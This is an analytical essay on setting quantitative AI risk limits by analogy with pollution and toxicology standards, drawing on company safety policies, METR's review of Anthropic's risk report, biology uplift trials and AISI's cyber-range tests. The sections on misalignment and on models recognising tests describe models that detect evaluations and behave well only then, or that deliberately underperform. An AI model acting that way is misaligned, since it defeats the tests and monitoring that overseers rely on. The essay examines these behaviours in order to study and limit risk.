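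The study scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and the researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Its benchmark comes from a framework that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had proposed with other researchers. A company that believes nobody can estimate these risks reliably would lose marks for declining to give a figure. But the low scores for risk tolerance do not depend much on subjective judgement, because anyone can check whether a document gives a number for it. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, and the new version doesn't give one either.

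The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded companies' safety practices more broadly. Anthropic again had the best overall grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Better testing helps a company estimate its risk, but the company still has to decide at what level of estimated risk it would stop.

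### Comparing a model with its competitors

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to weaken across the industry. When the baseline for marginal risk includes other companies' models, the marginal risks can add up to far less than the total risk.

Suppose four companies offer models that are equally useful to someone planning an attack, and that having at least one of them available raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by 2 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk, because attackers would use another. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, but the public still faces the extra 2 points. If all four release stronger models the following year and the increase grows to 4 points, each company can say the same thing again.

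Anthropic replies that the statement is still true. It argues that a company that acted alone in withdrawing its model would not make the public safer, and would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence its competitors. Anthropic also has rules meant to keep it from overlooking the total risk. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify proceeding when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must all approve the risk report.

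These rules make it less likely that the total will rise unnoticed, but they do not stop it from rising. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over all its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless. Critics worry most about this case, and Anthropic used it to justify changing its policy. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that neither commitment covers.

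OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

The reply is a reasonable defence of one company's decision, but it cannot justify the total risk. A factory owner in a polluted city could also say that closing one factory would barely change the air. Air quality limits apply to the concentration of pollution that people breathe, whatever its source, and the government has to divide the reductions among the factories. Anthropic accepts much of this, and states in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments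 are adequate.

### An outside review of a "low" risk

Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company judged residual risk without a numerical limit. It rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "low". The previous report had rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is. Readers can see from the change that the company is more worried, but they cannot compare either rating with a limit such as 1 in 5,000 a year.

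Anthropic reached the rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment in all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It based the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each of these grounds alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

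Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but a shared weakness could undermine them all at once. For example, if models can tell when they are being tested and behave better then, the evidence from earlier models and the tests of current ones could both be misleading. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

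In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training to make the models behave well.

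The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR said it had changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

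METR had more access for its second assessment, which covered the risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

METR's main reason for accepting the "low" rating for misalignment will weaken as models improve. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its safeguards and its evidence of good behaviour, the parts of the case that METR found least convincing. Toxicologists set a stricter limit when the evidence behind it is thin. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule that lowers the acceptable level of capability, although it does call for stronger arguments as models become more capable.

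## What is known about how AI capability relates to harm

Researchers have no exposure-response function for any serious harm from AI, but they have measured parts of one. They know how well models do on tests and how much models help people with certain tasks. They also know a little about how often criminals use models for hacking. Experts use judgement to estimate the rest.

### What would count as exposure

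A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is the easiest exposure measure to obtain. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anyone can compare two models on such a score, but it doesn't measure whether a person could use the answers.

Realistic tasks are closer to what an attacker would do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Its success rate on realistic tasks is therefore not a fixed property of the model in the way that a pollutant's concentration is a property of the air.

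The risk a model adds also depends on who can use it and how well its safeguards work. A strong model that fifty vetted researchers can use may add less risk than a weaker one that anyone can download. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent when testers tried to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking.

These measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose an attacker needs help with one task, and the figures from Irregular and OpenAI both apply to it. The chance of getting working help is the chance that the model answers multiplied by the chance that it can do the task:

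| Model | Attacker asks once | Attacker rewords the request up to ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 22% |

Astra is half as dangerous to the public if attackers give up after one refusal, but about 50 per cent more dangerous if they keep trying. This calculation assumes that each rewording of a request has an independent chance of success, which is probably wrong. But it shows why neither capability nor refusals alone are enough to measure exposure, which also depends on how persistent attackers are.

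### What would count as a response

Test results are plentiful, but they don't measure the deaths and financial losses that a limit is meant to prevent. For the gravest dangers, there are no such losses to count. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no real AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, so informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

A model's high test score leads to deaths only if people achieve more with the model than without it, misuse it and get past the defences. In biology, researchers have measured only how much more people achieve with a model. In hacking, they have measured what models can do alone and have started to record attacks.

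### Laboratory trials in biology

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. The most reliable way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run between June and August 2025.

In one study, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. Their tasks resembled stages in making a virus. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

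Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. WHO's interval for fine particles and deaths is much narrower, from 1.06 to 1.09. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI roughly tripled the success rate.

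There were signs of a smaller benefit. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the stage with AI than without it, and 69 per cent of those with AI grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

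The effect is much clearer in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 paper, reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. AI made no clear difference on one set of long virology questions.

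*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It adds that uplift may depend on what people already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trial of novices cannot measure how much AI helps such experts.

Developers' own trials often do not include laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. Experts scored the written plans, but nobody checked whether the plans would work. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also does not show how much either model helps compared with an internet search.

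### From the laboratory to an epidemic

Researchers ask experts to estimate how many people would go on to make a weapon, because no ethical trial can measure it. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarised forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. The forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then under various assumptions.

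| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but AI companies guard against misuse and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the forecast from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. The experts did not apply them to the 1.5 per cent case.

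Oddly, the experts saw slightly more danger in a high test score than in half of all non-experts being able to make influenza. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that they did not all have the same idea of how an epidemic would come about.

The institute's summary gives confidence intervals for the medians, which show how precisely the survey estimated them but not how much the experts disagreed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues at the institute, reports the spread of answers to a similar question from 30 top forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter were at or above 1 per cent. Those two values correspond to one such outbreak about every 20,000 years and one every century.

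Most of the experts in the first survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 did so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers implied that their forecast for 2028 should then rise to 1.5 per cent. The second panel answered after o3's result and still gave 0.3 per cent. The panels and the wording differed, so the comparison is rough, but the first group may have overestimated how much a test score would matter.

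Parry and colleagues also came closest to drawing an exposure-response function. They asked people to forecast the yearly risk of an outbreak given different results from a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did. These points lie close to a straight line, with the forecast yearly risk rising by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success.

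The line is based on opinion, and the forecasters misjudged the one part that researchers could check. Before they knew the result of the trial, their median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would succeed, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after learning the result. Among them, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

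A model with separate steps makes it easier to see which parts of an estimate rest on judgement. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplies six factors: the number of people with a given education, the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

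In this model, AI that coached people through both laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent and 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower medians, 0.1 and 0.6 per cent, also with wide ranges.

Some inputs, such as the number of science graduates, come from ordinary statistics, but others are almost entirely judgement. Righetti assumes that 3 in every 100 million science graduates would try to make a virus in a given year, and that such AI would double that number. There have been too few attackers to check either assumption. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may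 produce a very broad plausible range instead of a clear threshold.

### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help.

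| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

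Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence about the models' success rate on this network, because a true rate below 77 per cent would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI tested only one. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no one was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is useful for showing what the models can do under these conditions, but it does not measure the risk to a real company.

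Analysts can estimate losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each makes, the share that succeed and the cost of each success. Suppose 1,000 groups each attack 20 companies a year, 2 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000:

1,000 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $200 million a year

If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the loss triples to $600 million. If companies also use AI to repair their software and the success rate falls to 1 per cent, the loss returns to $200 million, even though the attackers' models are just as capable. Zero Energy provides evidence on the cost and success of attacks on one well-secured network that nobody was actively defending, but not on how many groups will attack or how quickly companies will respond.

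Evidence from actual attacks is beginning to appear. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. There was still no such observation on 3 November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

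This looks like a response to greater capability, but not necessarily to frontier models. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. A company that tests only its newest model would miss a rise in harm caused by older models that have become cheap.

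Some criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so a rise in AI-assisted attacks does not mean an equal rise in attacks overall. To work out how much harm AI adds, the NCSC would need to compare total losses with an estimate of losses without AI.

### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion directly in thousands of people, much as epidemiologists measure the effects of polluted air. Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire answer because the person gives up money.

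Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

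The chatbot's behavior in a conversation mattered far more than how long people had been using it. An analyst who measured exposure in weeks of use would have predicted the opposite, so a useful exposure measure would have to record the kind of conversation.

Estimating harm also requires deciding which changes of mind are harmful. Persuading someone to donate to charity is usually good, but the same skill could help a fraudster steal their savings. The experiments give good evidence that AI can persuade people, but they don't show how often people will use it to defraud others or distort an election, or how many victims would have resisted a human persuader.

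### Incident records and an epidemiology of AI

Public databases of AI incidents cover many kinds of harm. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies on news reports and voluntary submissions. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) calls such records essential but selective, because they include only failures visible enough for someone to report.

Incident databases also lack a denominator. If the number of users grows by half and journalists report twice as large a share of incidents, a database will show three times as many incidents even if AI is no more dangerous to each user. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by following a defined group of people and recording who dies, but no one does the equivalent for AI users.

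Tempest-Walters proposes recording routine uses of AI instead of waiting for failures. An AI judge would reduce each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight fields, which include the request, the recommendation, the reasons for it and how much harm a mistake could do. The judge would also score whether the recommendation followed the relevant policy and whether evidence supported it. The last two fields would record whether the professional overruled the AI and what replaced its answer.

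An AI system might advise a bank to refuse a mortgage because the applicant recently changed jobs. This advice may follow the bank's policy even if research shows that recent job changes are a poor predictor of default. The judge would then give the advice a high score for following policy and a low score for fitting the evidence, and flag it for the loan officer. Over thousands of cases, the bank could see which kinds of advice tend to be wrong. In a small trial on published exchanges, the two scores differed for 51 per cent of outputs.

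The proposal borrows a sound idea from medicine, where researchers could not reliably link cholesterol to heart disease until more than 500 laboratories had adopted a common way to measure it. But Tempest-Walters leaves the link between scores and actual harm to future research, so for now the scores would measure only exposure. Tempest-Walters also acknowledges that the proposal is circular, because one AI model judges another and may share its faults.

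The method works only where there are written policies, a body of evidence and an accountable person who can overrule the AI. Hospitals, banks and law firms have these, but a criminal using a downloaded model or an AI agent acting without a reviewer does not. A regulator could use this kind of epidemiology to find a pattern of bad medical advice, but would learn little from it about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

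### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas air does not change when a pollution monitor samples it. The model could hide an ability or behave well only while it is being tested. In a similar case, American regulators found in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it.

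Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 tests. If the tests resemble real use, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 3 per cent of similar situations. Now suppose it recognised 90 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other ten are informative, and the limit rises to 26 per cent. If the testers can't tell which tests were informative, or whether any were, they can't calculate a limit.

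More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would repeat the same measurement error. Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, but this may come too late for dangers that testers need to find before release.

The problem affects some kinds of evidence more than others. A model that breaks into a network in a test is capable of doing so, whether or not it detected the test. A failure or a record of good behaviour is harder to interpret. The laboratory trial is less affected than a test of the model alone because participants used AI for weeks of practical work, but a model could still have deliberately given them worse answers.

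### Results that expire

Evidence about AI models goes out of date faster than evidence about fine particles, where a study from 2005 is still informative. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when companies already had newer models. The trial is now more than a year old, and its central finding applies to models that an attacker would no longer choose.

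In April 2026, AISI announced that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two models had solved Zero Energy, a hardened cyber range, when AISI first tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

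A finding that a model is dangerous stays valid for longer than a finding that it is safe. If one model can break into a network, a more capable successor probably can too, unless someone repairs the network or adds safeguards. But the successor to a model that cannot help a novice in the laboratory might be able to. An agency could therefore set an expiry date on reassuring results and repeat the study whenever a much stronger model appears. Repeating an eight-week trial with 153 people would be expensive, and might still be too slow.

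### Grading the evidence

WHO has not graded evidence on AI, but its scheme for air pollution is easy to apply. Under that scheme, randomised experiments start at high certainty and observational studies at moderate. The grades below are for the claim that more capable AI causes more of each harm. They are judgements, and other graders might set some of them one level higher or lower.

| Evidence | Harm | Start | Bias | Indirectness | Inconsistency | Imprecision | Publication bias | Certainty |
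|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology uplift trials | Epidemics | High | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Very low |
| Zero Energy | Losses from cyberattacks | Moderate | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Very low |
| NCSC reports of attacks | Losses from cyberattacks | Moderate | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Very low |
| Persuasion experiments | Fraud and political manipulation | High | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Incident databases | All kinds | Moderate | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Very low |

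Indirectness lowers the ratings most. The biology trials and Zero Energy lose two levels for it because their participants, tasks and conditions are so far from a real attack. The biology trials lose one more level because the large effect found in computer-based tasks did not reappear in the laboratory, and another because so few people succeeded there. The NCSC's reports concern real attacks, but they depend on what victims notice and disclose, and the phrase "a marked rise" gives no figure for the increase.

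The table omits forecasts of epidemics because the scheme grades observations, and forecasts are opinions about events nobody has observed. Even if it did grade them, they could hardly rate above very low certainty, because their answers differ by a factor of 200.

The same evidence would support narrower claims much more strongly. GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off can almost certainly break into Zero Energy, and there is good evidence that AI can persuade people to give money.

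Evidence linking AI capability to losses from cyberattacks could reach moderate certainty within a few years. Attacks are frequent, victims can put a price on the damage, and observational evidence starts at moderate certainty. Agencies or insurers would need to track losses in a fixed group of companies, record whether AI was involved, and compare the figures as more capable models spread. If losses rose steadily with capability, this exposure-response gradient could raise the grade by one level and offset a weakness elsewhere in the evidence.

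Fraud is also a good candidate. Researchers could run randomised experiments in which volunteers risk small amounts of real money, and check the results against bank records of actual fraud. Such evidence would start with a rating of high and would still be moderate if it lost one level. Evidence on errors in medical or financial advice might also reach moderate if someone completes the research that Tempest-Walters proposes.

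The evidence linking AI capability to epidemics and loss of control over AI will probably remain at very low certainty. Researchers can improve the evidence on what models can do, and a larger laboratory trial with current models would narrow the interval considerably. But nobody can run a trial whose outcome is an epidemic, and direct evidence of the link between capability and deaths would come only from the disasters that a limit is meant to prevent.

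## Deriving an AI limit from evidence of harm

There are two ways to derive an AI limit from evidence. WHO looks for the lowest exposure that does harm, while toxicologists start from a dose that did no visible harm and set the limit some margin below it. WHO's method could eventually produce a number for cyberattacks but not for epidemics. The toxicologists' method can produce a number for either, but convention determines most of it.

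Both methods need a scale of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.

### Cyberattacks

WHO's first step is to pool studies of how much harm rises with exposure, and it needs at least three that cover the same pollutant and outcome. No study has measured how much losses from cyberattacks rise with exposure to AI, and the certainty of the evidence is very low, so under WHO's normal rules the procedure stops at this step. The evidence on persuasion has low certainty, which is also not enough.

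Better data could change this within a few years, and an invented example shows what the remaining steps would yield. Suppose investigators in five countries record which models attackers use. The least capable models with which they confidently find extra losses have 146, 148, 149, 151 and 151 points. These happen to be the scores that Epoch AI gives five models released by Chinese developers between January and April 2026. Averaging them, as WHO did for fine particles, gives:

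(146 + 148 + 149 + 151 + 151) ÷ 5 = 149

If any increase in losses counts as harm, the guideline value is 149. GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 is 13 points above it. Different invented scores would probably lead to the same conclusion. The NCSC has linked cheaper attacks partly to open models, which are less capable than frontier models. If attackers cause extra losses with open models, the strongest models in use are already above the lowest harmful level.

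Two of WHO's steps are harder to justify for hacking than for air pollution. Air pollution has no known health benefits to weigh against the deaths it causes, but a model that finds weaknesses in software also helps companies repair them. WHO also checks that harm rises steadily from the lowest exposure it uses, whereas losses from cyberattacks might fall over some range of AI capability if defenders gain more than attackers. An agency would therefore have to subtract the losses that AI prevented from those it caused.

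The result would also depend on when investigators began recording which models attackers used. If they began only in 2026, they could not find harm from the weaker models of 2024, and the guideline value would be too high. WHO's value for PM10 has a similar flaw.

A general index is a crude measure of exposure because a model that specialises in hacking may have a low overall score. Epoch publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which includes hacking benchmarks that the general index leaves out. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining capability tests with analysis of the attackers and the likely damage. WHO's procedure lacks data on both here.

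Developers would meet a guideline value of 149 by keeping the hacking help that the public can get from their models at or below that level. A company that runs a stronger model on its own servers could refuse requests or vet users. Users can remove refusals from a model they download, so a company that wants to release a stronger model for download would have to train the ability out first or keep the model private. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so exposure would not fall quickly after a developer complied.

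### Epidemics

The procedure fails at the first step for an epidemic that AI helped to cause, because there are no cases from which a relative risk or a lowest harmful exposure can be estimated. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts this with medicine, where side effects are likely to appear in developers' tests often enough for ordinary statistics to be used. It adds that some of the relevant events for frontier AI may not have been imagined yet.

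WHO's rules leave two options when the evidence is this weak, and neither requires a number:

| Result | When WHO would use it | What it would ask of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline value | Evidence of at least moderate certainty | Keep the capability available to the public at or below the value |
| Conditional recommendation | Weaker evidence, but widespread exposure and severe effects | Observe a specific restriction until new evidence justifies changing it |
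| Good practice statement | Confidence that an action does far more good than harm, without evidence for a number | Carry out the action, with no ceiling on capability |

A good practice statement on biology could follow WHO's statement on black carbon. Developers would test every frontier model for biological uplift with a common method, report the results to an agency, and maintain safeguards against misuse, but they could still release a model of any capability. WHO allows such statements to draw on indirect evidence, ethical principles and the good practices of reputable institutions, so an agency could start with what the more careful companies already do.

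The statement could also include figures that are not limits, as WHO's statement on ultrafine particles does. An agency could call a model's score on a troubleshooting test high if it is higher than most expert virologists' scores, and examine models with high scores first.

A conditional recommendation would require more. Epidemics arguably meet WHO's conditions, because more than a billion people use AI and the effects would be severe. The agency might recommend that developers not publish downloadable models that clearly help novices with laboratory work. A developer would then have to run a trial before publishing a model, and not publish it if novices did better with it than without it. The agency would also have to specify the trial's minimum size, because a small trial could easily miss a real effect.

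### A margin below a model that seems safe

For AI, the nearest equivalent of the toxicologists' harmless dose is the most capable model that people have used widely without detected harm.

An agency would first have to decide how long a model must be in use before its record counts as evidence. WHO's reviews of long-term exposure excluded studies with less than a year of data. The table applies three possible periods to epidemics as of early December 2026, using Epoch's scores and a margin of 7 points. It assumes that each starting model was in wide use from its release.

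| Minimum period of use | Most capable model that qualifies | Score | Limit | A model near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) |
| One year | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 146 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) |
| Two years | o1-mini | 137 | 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |

Changing only the period moves the limit by 25 points. With a one-year period, developers would have to withdraw Gemini 3 Pro and every stronger model, although none of them has caused a known epidemic. Safety margins in toxicology also rule out doses that did no visible harm, but withdrawing a widely used model costs far more than keeping antimony out of pipes.

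The method also can't raise the limit if every company follows it, because no model above 146 would be released and so none could build up a record of safe use. Toxicologists avoid this problem by giving higher doses to rats. The closest equivalent for AI would be to let vetted users work with stronger models under observation, but those users are the least likely to attempt an attack.

### Why the margin cannot be a factor of ten

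Dividing a score on Epoch's index by 10, as toxicologists would divide a dose, gives a meaningless result because the index has no true zero. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153 would become about 15, far below any model that Epoch lists. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the gaps between models would be the same, but Gemini 3 Pro would score 53. A tenth of that is about 5, which is 105 on the original scale.

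Temperature has the same problem. A tenth of 20°C is 2°C, but 20°C is also 68°F, and a tenth of that is 6.8°F, or −14°C. A dose in milligrams can be divided because zero means none of the substance in any unit. Item response theory is a method for inferring people's ability from their test answers. Wallmark and Wiberg, statisticians at Umeå University, point out that its usual scale also has no fixed unit or origin.

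Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain in ECI score should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so an agency can subtract a margin in points. It can also convert that margin into time. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a margin of 7 points is about six months of progress.

The two forms of the margin would no longer match if progress changed speed. Models that do not reason step by step before answering improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate 7 points would take 14 months. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, 7 points would take three months. A margin in time suits an agency that wants a fixed period to notice harm and prepare defences, while a margin in points better covers a gap in capability, for example if real attackers get more out of a model than testers do.

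Some measures of capability have a true zero, so they can be meaningfully divided. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and a tenth of a ten-hour horizon is one hour. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. A factor of 10 would correspond to about 17 points, or 14 months of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a logarithmic scale for time horizons. On that scale, the factors that toxicologists would multiply become margins that an agency can add.

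Copying their numbers would still be a mistake. The total factor of 1,000 for antimony would convert to 50 points, if the conversion holds over such a range. Subtracting 50 from Gemini 3 Pro's score gives 103, about the level of Falcon-40B, a model from May 2023. Raman and colleagues recommend adequate margins of safety in AI thresholds, and the reasons behind the factors do apply to AI, because an average user differs from a skilled attacker and a few months of use differ from many years. But nobody has measured how many points either difference corresponds to, so a margin of 7 points is no easier to justify than one of 4 or 17.

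Measurement error takes up part of any margin. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159 to 166, almost as wide as the 7-point margin. A model that appears to be just within the limit could be 3 points above it. An agency could borrow a rule from the benchmark dose and compare the upper end of a model's interval with the limit. This would give developers a reason to test thoroughly. The agency would also have to define the limit relative to a named model, because Epoch's scores shift slightly as it adds results.

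### What a clean record proves

The margin is only as reliable as the claim that the starting model does no harm. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so people have used models like it widely for about four years without a known AI-enabled epidemic. We can calculate how large the yearly risk could be despite that record.

If the probability of an epidemic is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so long a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

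upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Years without an event | Upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Four clean years are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53 per cent. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and hardly anyone believes the risk is so high. It would take about 1,000 clean years to confirm from the record alone that the risk is no higher than 0.3 per cent, the experts' median forecast for epidemics of any human cause. Confirming that it is below 1 in 5,000, HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents, would take about 15,000 years.

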